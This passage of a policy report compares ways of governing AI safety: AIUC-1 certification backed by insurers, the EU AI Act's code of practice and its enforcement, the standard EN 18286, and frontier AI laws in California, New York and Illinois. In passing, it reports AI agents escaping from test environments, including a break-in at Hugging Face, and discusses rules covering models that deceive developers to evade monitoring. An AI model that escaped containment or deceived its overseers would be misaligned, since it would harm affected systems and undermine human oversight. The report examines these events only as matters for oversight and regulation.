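| Who has to agree | INCITS/AI, then the national bodies in SC 42; anyone can comment beforehand | AIUC, with advice from its partners and security leaders |
| Independence | NIST sells neither audits nor insurance | AIUC writes the standard, tests, certifies and sells insurance |
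| Recognition | No legal force; laws and contracts could refer to a finished ISO/IEC standard | No legal force of its own; depends on buyers, insurers and professional bodies |
| Upkeep | SC 42; the first edition can stay unchanged for five years | AIUC, for as long as the business lasts |

A quarterly standard would go through six releases in the 18 months NIST took to get from launch to the end of its first full comment period. AIUC can work this fast because it needs nobody's consent. Its security leaders represent customers, who have good reason to want strict rules for vendors but less reason to protect people outside the contract, such as the owner of a server that an agent breaks into. National delegations also represent those people imperfectly, but they have to deal with sustained objections from any important interest.

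Neither text is legally binding, but AIUC-1 has quickly gained recognition in the market. In August 2026 Lovable became the first platform for coding agents to obtain a certificate, which came with insurance underwritten at Lloyd's of London (Stan, 2026, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*). In October the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, joined AIUC in offering a certification of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA already governs SOC 2, a widely used audit report on service companies' controls, so its support may make purchasing departments take the newer certificate seriously, though it does not show that certified agents are safer.

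The two approaches could complement each other. SC 42 could adopt a stable documentation standard, and a certifier could decide every quarter which of the standard's recommended fields to make compulsory. The standard would then have broad consent, and the changing list of compulsory fields would be short enough for outsiders to follow.

### Do insurers want a current standard?

The case for having insurers maintain a standard is that they lose money when it falls out of date, because an insurer that certifies a badly protected agent may have to pay for the damage. Trout and colleagues suggest that some standards could become a minimum condition for insurance, and they want governments to recognise effective private standards in official guidance or procurement. Four of the report's authors work for AIUC, which would benefit if governments and insurers took this advice.

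AIUC acknowledges a commercial interest in outside certification and recommends that banks be free to use any equivalent method. The conflict of interest is still considerable. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were too generous. If AIUC were strict, it would lose certification customers and therefore insurance customers.

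AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would cost the company money directly. The rating agencies were in a different position because they did not have to compensate investors for a bad rating. The strength of AIUC's incentive depends on who bears the losses. If the insurers at Lloyd's pay most of a claim, AIUC would suffer more slowly, mainly through damage to its reputation and the terms it gets in future.

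Insurers' record so far is mixed. They founded Underwriters Laboratories when electricity was new, but electrical fires were common, their cost was mostly insurable, and an appliance that passed a test stayed the same afterwards. Trout and colleagues report that most of the risk from AI agents falls, unpriced, under existing policies that were not written for it. The Lloyd's underwriters in one survey evidently did not look closely, despite having money at stake. Nearly half thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

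An insurer can also respond to a new danger by raising the premium or excluding the danger from the policy, both of which are cheaper than improving a standard. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding some losses that insurers cannot yet bear, such as those from a failure at the company that supplies the model. This makes sense because three suppliers account for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce thousands of claims at once. But an insurer with this exclusion has little financial reason to keep the standard current on failures of the frontier model itself.

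Separating the jobs of writing, testing, certifying and insuring would reduce the conflict of interest. It would not solve a more basic problem, which is that an insurer's loss stops at the limit of the policy while the public's does not. If a control prevents an accident that has probability *p*, causes damage *L* and falls under a policy with limit *C*, then:

insurer's expected saving = *p* × min(*L*, *C*)

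public's expected saving = *p* × *L*

In an invented example, an insurer sells a policy with a limit of $50 million, and two controls could be added to the standard. The first removes a 10% yearly chance of a $2 million loss from wrong refunds. This prevents an average loss of $200,000 a year, all of which the insurer would have covered. The second removes a 0.1% yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster. This prevents an average loss of $10 million a year, but saves the insurer only $50,000 because the policy pays at most $50 million. An insurer with time for one revision this quarter would choose the first control, although the second prevents 50 times as much loss overall.

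The incentive argument therefore holds fairly well for frequent, moderate losses that a policy covers, such as bad refunds or leaked customer records. For these, a quarterly standard backed by an insurer may well stay more current than anything SC 42 produces. The argument fails for the catastrophic risks that frontier safety frameworks address. Trout and colleagues accept that ordinary insurance cannot cover those risks, and suggest other arrangements, including government backstops and a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers. Members of a mutual would pay for one another's accidents, so they would have a reason to inspect one another's precautions, at least for losses the mutual could afford to pay.

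## The European Union's code of practice and the standards meant to follow it

NIST's zero drafts and AIUC-1 have no legal force until a law or a contract refers to them. The European Union began with the law. Its AI Act, published in July 2024, imposes general duties and sets out what a company gains by following more detailed texts, none of which was finished at the time. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the duties on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. A code of practice for these models was ready a year earlier, but there is still no harmonised standard for them.

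### Three ways to show compliance

Article 53 of the act applies to every provider of a GPAI model, meaning a company that develops one and places it on the EU market. The provider must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models, which the act calls models "with systemic risk", must also evaluate those models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 51 puts a model in this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

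These duties are short. Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. A provider can fill the gap in three ways:

| Route | Articles | What the provider gains | Available for GPAI models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a code of practice | 53(4), 55(2), 56 | It can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists | Yes, since August 2025 |
| Follow a harmonised standard | 40, 53(4), 55(2) | A presumption of conformity with the duties that the standard covers | No |
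| Use its own method | 53(4), 55(2) | Nothing in advance; it has to convince the Commission that the method is adequate | Yes |

The first two routes, meeting a harmonised standard and following the code, differ mainly in who has to prove compliance. If a company meets a harmonised standard, the authorities must presume that it complies with the law on the points the standard covers. A company that follows the code has good evidence of compliance but no such presumption, and the code's statement of objectives says that adherence is not conclusive evidence. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service last updated in October 2026, notes that only the standards give the presumption.

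Signing still has legal value, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take into account a company's commitments under a code when setting a fine.

### A code in nine months

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took a little over nine months to write. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the GPAI rules, began the drafting process on 30 September 2024 with almost 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and public authorities. Independent experts chaired the working groups and drafted the text. They included Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Marta Ziosi, later the lead author of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, each followed by comments, and the final text on 10 July 2025. This was ten weeks after the date set in the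 act, but three weeks before the GPAI duties began to apply.

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all GPAI providers, while the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

About two dozen companies were on the first list of signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act. No large Chinese developer was on the list either. The act binds anyone who places a model on the EU market, whether or not they signed the Code.

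The safety and security chapter contains ten commitments:

| Commitment | What a signatory promises |
|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Write, follow and update a safety framework |
| 2. Risk identification | Look for systemic risks, always including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model |
| 3. Risk analysis | Test the model and estimate how likely and how severe each risk is |
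| 4. Risk acceptance | Decide in advance which level of risk is acceptable, and not proceed if the model exceeds it |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Put safeguards on the model throughout its life |
| 6. Security mitigations | Protect the model against theft and unauthorised access |
| 7. Model reports | Send the AI Office a report on the model and its risks by the time of release |
| 8. Responsibilities | Decide who in the company is responsible for managing systemic risk |
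| 9. Serious incidents | Track incidents and send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| 10. Records | Keep documentation, and publish summaries where necessary |

Most of this resembles the frameworks that companies published voluntarily. But a company that used to explain on its website why a model was safe enough now has to explain it to a regulator, who can ask questions. Companies also can no longer choose whether to address the four risks in the second commitment. OpenAI, for instance, dropped persuasion from its own framework a few months before the Code made harmful manipulation a compulsory subject.

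The Code goes no further than NIST or the British government on the fourth commitment. A signatory must have and justify criteria for unacceptable risk, but it chooses the criteria itself.

### Duties that move with the field

The Code avoids much of the trouble with fixed numbers by referring to what the field currently does. Its glossary defines "best practice" as whatever providers of models with systemic risk accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks. "State of the art" means the most advanced research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. An "appropriate" measure is suitable and necessary for its purpose, and a company can meet that standard through best practice, the state of the art or something newer. The Code is stricter about some tasks. For example, model evaluations must be at least state of the art.

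A duty can therefore become stricter without anyone editing the text, even in response to events its drafters did not foresee. A signatory that tested a hacking agent in September 2025 on a machine with an open internet connection could have argued that other developers did the same. A year later, after agents had escaped from several companies' tests and three governments had published advice on containing them, the same test would be much harder to defend.

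This creates uncertainty for both companies and the AI Office. A company cannot look up its duty, because it depends on what competitors were doing at the time, and they keep much of that secret. To show that a test fell short of best practice, the AI Office would have to prove what other providers accepted at the time. Published guidance helps. The American agencies' practices on incidents and the British institute's statement are voluntary, but either side in a dispute could cite them as evidence of what informed people recommended in October 2026.

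The definition of "best practice" is also somewhat circular. If the test is acceptance among providers, and all of them neglect a precaution, then neglecting it counts as best practice. The reference to the state of the art is meant to prevent this, since researchers outside the companies can advance it. This safeguard works only where the Code sets the state of the art as the standard, or where the AI Office can show that best practice would not be enough to make a measure appropriate.

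ISO and IEC would not allow a word like "appropriate" in a requirement. The Code could include it because a regulator with technical staff would read the result. This makes the Code more durable than a standard, but it also depends more on how good its enforcers are.

### Commitment 8, step by step

The commitment on responsibilities shows how much the Code leaves open. It has three measures, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses at length. Under Measure 8.1, a signatory has to define and allocate four responsibilities:

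- **Oversight:** supervising how the company manages systemic risk
- **Ownership:** managing the risks directly
- **Support and monitoring:** helping the risk owners and checking on their work
- **Assurance:** giving the board an independent view of whether all this is adequate

A developer might give oversight to a board committee, ownership to the head of research, support and monitoring to a chief risk officer, and assurance to its internal auditors. The Code presumes roughly this arrangement is sufficient, provided the chief risk officer doesn't also run research or product development. Another company could divide the work differently but would have to explain why that was appropriate.

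| Measure | What the signatory must do | What it may choose | What the AI Office can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 | Allocate the four responsibilities and describe the allocation in its framework | Which people or committees hold them | Whether the framework describes them, and whether the same person does the work and checks it |
| 8.2 | Give these people staff, money, information and computing power | How much of each | Budgets, staff numbers and records of computing time |
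| 8.3 | Promote a healthy risk culture | By what means | Staff surveys, internal complaints and what happened to people who raised concerns |

The first row is fairly actionable, since two officials reading the same framework would probably agree on whether all four responsibilities have a holder. They could disagree about the second row. If the risk officer has 12 staff and asked for 30, one official might consider 12 appropriate for a company of that size, while the other might want to know which tests the team had to skip. They would have only indirect evidence for the third row, since a company can run an annual survey and still have a culture where nobody dares to delay a launch.

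The Commission's report is meant to help companies with such questions. It interprets each measure in the usual legal way, by its wording, the surrounding law and its purpose. It also considers two general principles of EU law. Proportionality would let a small developer combine some of the roles. *Effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have a practical effect, would count against combining them so far that people check their own work. The report then compares the measures with practices in other safety-critical industries and sets out what providers should do first, including a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

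The Code explains the law, and the report now explains one of the Code's ten commitments. The report provides a checklist that the Code lacks here, making the measure much easier to audit. But it came out on 28 October 2026, 15 months after the Code and nearly three months after enforcement began, so signatories had to allocate their responsibilities long before they could read it.

The report is also the best evidence that the Code had not changed by late October. In it, Commitment 8 has the same number and the same three measures as in July 2025, so the Commission was still interpreting the original text. Under Article 56, the AI Office is supposed to encourage revisions, particularly when standards emerge. So far it seems to have relied on the moving definitions and on explanations like this report.

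### The first months of enforcement

The GPAI duties applied for a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, lists the new powers by article. The AI Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order a company to take corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

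The AI Office used the first of these powers within about three weeks. It sent its first formal requests, headed "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, found the supervision before August very cooperative. The requests showed that the AI Office now expected companies to have checked whether their models fell under the rules, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. It also expected them to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55.

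If Mätzler describes that expectation accurately, the Code matters a good deal to companies that never signed it. The act lets them use any adequate method, but in practice they may have to show that their method achieves what the Code's chapters achieve. That would make the Code the measure of compliance even for its critics. This is probably unavoidable, because an official who has to judge an unfamiliar safety process will compare it with the one detailed text available.

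*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports that the letters went to more than 30 recipients. It describes two sets of questions, one about the safety of the most advanced models and another about copyright and transparency. The second set was aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published a summary of their training data.

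The AI Office was also dealing with the agents that had escaped from tests in the summer. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the act, complained that the EU had learned about the break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post, according to the Yicai report. OpenAI had signed the Code, which commits signatories to report serious incidents. Either the event did not meet the Code's definition of a serious incident, or the reporting did not work as intended while there was still no penalty for failing to report.

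On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

A month later the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had asked companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor people's use of models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests to these two companies concerned the summer's incidents, and that the AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the act covers the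 incidents at all. One difficulty is that its duties fall on companies that place a model on the market, whereas these agents got out during testing. If the law doesn't cover a model under test until its release, the EU's rules have the same gap as the British advice of 2023, even though they are backed by fines.

The AI Office also has limited capacity. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each provider that received a letter, although other units share the work. The office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on GPAI models, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser. These should help it decide where to look. Applying terms such as "state of the art" is a lot of work for a team this size, since somebody has to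 know what the state of the art is for every risk in the Code.

The public record so far contains warnings and requests for information, but no fines and no restrictions on models. Four months is too short to conclude much from that.

### The standards that came late

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, and the harmonised standards for these systems were supposed to be ready first. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assists in surgery. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for these systems, including on risk management, data and human oversight, and Article 17 requires their providers to have a quality management system.

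Harmonised standards start with a formal request from the Commission to a recognised European standards body. For AI, the bodies are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies. They set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. When the committee delivers a standard, the Commission assesses it and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity begins with this step, called citation. In its revised request, the Commission restates that the presumption covers only the requirements that the standard, or the cited part of it, addresses.

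| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards, a year before the act becomes law |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates the request and extends the deadline to August |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline |
| 29 May 2026 | The Council and the Parliament adopt Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postpones the high-risk rules |
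| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286:2026 |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 becomes the first harmonised standard under the act |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for high-risk systems used on their own |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

Most of these dates come from the Parliament's research service. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system* (2026) gives the adoption date.

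Some of the delay was predictable. The committee began before it knew the final text of the law, and the second deadline came only two months after the updated request. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each should cover. The European Commission reported this in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

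The committee could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management, as it stood. The Commission assessed it against Article 17 and found it unsuitable because the two have fundamentally different concepts of risk and different objectives. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a hiring tool rejects qualified older applicants and none of them finds out, they lose jobs, but the vendor's objectives may be unaffected. A company with a 42001 certificate will have done some of the work of complying with the act, but the certificate gives it no presumption of conformity.

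Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. Among its reasons, it cites the lack of standards, which the private committees responsible had failed to deliver on time. Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU only gave itself more time.

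If the rules had applied without standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves what requirements such as an adequate level of accuracy meant, and would have risked fines if they guessed wrong. Postponing the rules avoided this, but it left job applicants and exam candidates without the new protections for another 16 months. It also gave companies that dislike the rules an incentive to slow the standards down, since they now know that late standards can delay the rules.

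Article 41 of the act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when standards are late or inadequate. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to do so at that stage, though it might issue guidance to fill the gap and would reconsider if the finished standards were deficient.

### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286 sets requirements for the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI systems, in any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard supporting the act and as part of a broader suite. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it applied as a harmonised standard from 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The Commission announced the citation five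 days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The process took 41 months from the first request to the first citation.

A vendor of hiring software can now build its quality system to EN 18286 and expect the authorities to presume that the system meets Article 17. The vendor has almost 14 months before that duty begins. The presumption doesn't cover the software's accuracy or the data used to develop it, which other articles govern. The standards on those subjects were still under development in October 2026, so the vendor can rely only on the text of the act and any drafts it can obtain.

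The standard on how to organise the work came before the standards on how a system performs, as happened at ISO and IEC. A vendor that meets the first standard can still sell a tool that discriminates.

### Who sits on the committee

Because a cited standard has legal effects, it matters who writes it. The EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) that there is an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that standards bodies seemed to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. An engineer can say how to measure a hiring tool's error rates for women and men, but a committee that writes the largest acceptable difference into a standard is making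 a political decision.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work and that outsiders could not see who was taking part. It wanted the Commission to publish the minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests. It had asked the Commission for the affiliations and minutes in May, and the Commission replied in late August that the department responsible did not have them.

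CEN and CENELEC answered in an annex to the Commission's reply. Their rules keep working documents within the bodies that cooperate on a standard, but before a formal vote every draft goes to a public enquiry, where all interested parties can comment through the national members. They said they had done more to inform the public about AI than was customary for other standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) similarly cites a code of conduct that includes transparency and that every participant must respect. Under the same code, however, participants are not to reveal who said what, or for whom they work, without consent.

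The Commission defended much of this. It argued that industry experts have to take part because they have the technical knowledge and their companies will use the standards. It said that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. It also argued that the court's ruling on access does not apply to drafts, because they are not yet law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards.

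The two sides disagree even about the committee's makeup. The Commission cited a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. Corporate Europe Observatory says large technology companies are overrepresented. Both could be right, since an "independent" may be a consultant with corporate clients, and a company that pays five people to attend every meeting has more influence than five volunteers who come when they can. Outsiders can't settle the question because the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, and the platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert.

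Civil society organisations representing small businesses, consumers, trade unions and the environment follow the standards work with EU funding, and some lead parts of it. Small Business Standards chairs the working group that wrote EN 18286. The consumer body ANEC contributed to that standard from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards for everything from toys to lifts, and the trade unions' confederation receives €366,000. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of taking part remain obstacles for these groups.

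In a letter of 30 April, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho (2026), asked the Commission for a meeting on whether it could legally require more openness and how officials would handle requests for documents. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records her decision of 25 November, in which she found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their work before approving it, and was trying to involve more of civil society. She still encouraged it to use the means at its disposal to make the bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions. The European Ombudsman announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

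The Commission therefore won on the legal point, but the complaint's central demand is still reasonable. Publishing affiliations would take little effort and would not stop industry experts from taking part. Drafts are indeed not yet law, but people who want to influence a rule need to see it before it becomes law, and the public enquiry comes after the experts have made most of the choices.

### A draft of a standard, or a substitute for one?

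The act treats the GPAI Code as a temporary measure that providers may rely on until a harmonised standard appears. The Code would presumably supply much of that standard's content. By October 2026, however, the Commission had not requested any standard for GPAI models. Without a request, there can be no harmonised standard and so no presumption of conformity. If the Commission made the request in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, citation would come in June 2030.

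The Code would also need a good deal of rewriting. The Commission assesses harmonised standards with a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, requirements have to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests have to be reproducible. Requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. Measure 8.2 of the Code is entirely about a company's resources, and much of the rest depends on the word "appropriate". EN 18286 shows that the Commission will accept a standard about an organisation where the act itself requires a quality system, but Article 55 does not require one of GPAI providers.

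Some parts of the Code could move into standards fairly easily. A standard could specify what an incident report contains and when it is due, how long a company keeps its records, and how it protects model weights. ISO and IEC have already started a project on the data elements of incident reports. Since the presumption of conformity applies to whatever a standard covers, standards bodies could take up these parts one at a time while the Code continued to govern the rest. Risk acceptance should stay out of the standards for now, because there is no agreed test for it and a committee that invented one would be deciding for the public in private.

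For now, the Code is a substitute for the standards meant to follow it. The Commission refers companies to it, the AI Office builds its questions around it, and officials are working on interpreting it. In some ways it suits this purpose better than a standard. It took less than a quarter of the time that EN 18286 took, its drafts were public, and its terms can keep up with the technology. But signatories have less legal certainty than under a standard, and the public has fewer formal safeguards once the text is finished. The Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection to a harmonised standard and ask the Commission to withdraw the citation, but that procedure does not apply to the Code.

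A standardisation request for general-purpose AI models would be the clearest sign that the Commission wants something more permanent than the Code. The request could start with incident reports and security, where the Code's wording is already close to what a standards committee could use.

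## State laws that refer to best practice: California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois require each large developer to publish its own safety framework and explain in it how the company uses standards and best practices written by others. California was first, in 2025, and New York and Illinois adopted most of its wording in 2026. This approach is lighter than that of the European Commission, which refers companies to one code and judges them largely by it.

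### A duty to explain

California's legislature first tried to bind developers more directly with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that, after that dispute, state bills on frontier AI moved towards transparency and away from liability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report for the governor, supplied the principle of "trust but verify". The resulting bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026.

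California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's default threshold for systemic risk. The main duties apply to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. The first is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Others include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the company's own use of its models.

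The clause doesn't oblige a company to follow any particular standard. It works roughly like this:

1. Someone outside the legislature publishes or revises a text, as three US agencies did with their incident practices in October 2026.
2. The developer has to review its framework at least once a year, and decides then whether to adopt the new advice.
3. If it makes a material change, it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.
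4. From then on it has a legal duty to do what it wrote.

Legislators don't vote at any of these steps, so the content can change every year under the same statute. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank AEI, favors mandated transparency for this reason, calling it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

The second step is the weak one. A company could write "We monitor relevant standards and adopt those that suit our models" and arguably have described its approach without saying which standards it had read.

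SB 53 ties incident reporting more closely to outside texts. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's, and a developer can then declare that it will follow that document instead. The state then treats following the document as complying with the reporting duty and failing to follow it as a violation of state law, so voluntary guidance would become binding on a developer that made the declaration. The October practices could be used this way only if their advice on notifying the government matched California's deadlines.

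### Consensus among a handful of companies

SB 53 does not define "industry-consensus best practices". The legislature's findings mention one, publishing a framework. That was an easy case because most leading developers had already promised to do it.

Consensus is harder to judge for more specific practices. Suppose six companies are large enough for the law to apply, and four of them restrict their agents to a list of permitted network addresses. That is a consensus under a majority rule, but it may not be under the ISO and IEC definition, because the other two companies are a third of the industry and could keep opposing the practice indefinitely. The answer could also depend on whether "industry" includes computer security firms, where such lists were normal long before anyone tested an AI agent.

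With so few companies, one large developer can prevent a consensus by doing something else. All six could also settle on a weak practice, which would then be the consensus. The references to national and international standards offer some protection, because outsiders help to write those. But the published ISO and IEC standards hardly deal with frontier models, so for now the clause refers mostly to texts that the industry writes about itself. "Published best practices, including those of government agencies" would have been a better phrase, because anyone can check whether an agency has published something.

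### Breaking one's own promise

A large developer that does not follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The same penalty applies to misleading statements about compliance, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

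Suppose a company's framework promises two weeks of outside testing before each release, and the company releases a model after four days. The attorney general only has to compare the promise with the record, without proving that two weeks is best practice or that anyone was harmed. This should be much easier than enforcing the EU code's requirement for "appropriate" measures. But a company that had promised only "adequate" testing could release after the same four days and would probably be safe from enforcement.

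A company can also avoid the penalty by changing its promise before acting against it. It has to publish its reasons but doesn't need anyone's approval. The penalty therefore mainly deters companies from breaking promises they still want to be seen making.

The maximum penalty is also small. For a company with revenue of $500 million, it is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the EU's ceiling is at least 3%. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that lawmakers also dropped a duty to describe testing "in specific detail" and a yearly outside audit from 2030. New York has since included some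 of that detail in its own law, and Illinois has included the audit in its law.

### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's law started out stricter. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (November 2025), by the advocacy group ARI, praised the state's RAISE Act for requiring reasonable safeguards and barring companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The final version replaced that text with one close to California's. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the state's House by 110 votes to none (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)) and was signed on 6 July, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*.

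The table draws on the texts of the laws, including the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework duty from 1 January 2028 |
| Framework | Describes how the company "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | As in California |
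| Report on a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened | As in New York |
| Imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

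New York also gave an office in its financial regulator the power to make rules, including further reporting and publication requirements. California's Department of Technology can only make yearly recommendations for updating the definitions of who and what the law covers. ARI considers this kind of limit a serious flaw. It wants any federal law to let agencies start a formal standard-setting process, draw on industry best practice, and hold companies to the resulting standards.

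The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois have limited effect because all three laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test meant to provoke it. Most of the escapes by agents from tests in the summer of 2026 would probably have met none of these conditions, so the laws would not have required developers to report them.

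Developers may follow the strictest of the three laws everywhere. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many companies to do this, and OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

### What will an Illinois auditor audit?

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

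The auditor has to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which cover how to gather evidence and stay independent, but not how long a red team should work or which results should stop a release. The auditor has to rely on the ten subjects in the act and the company's own framework for those questions.

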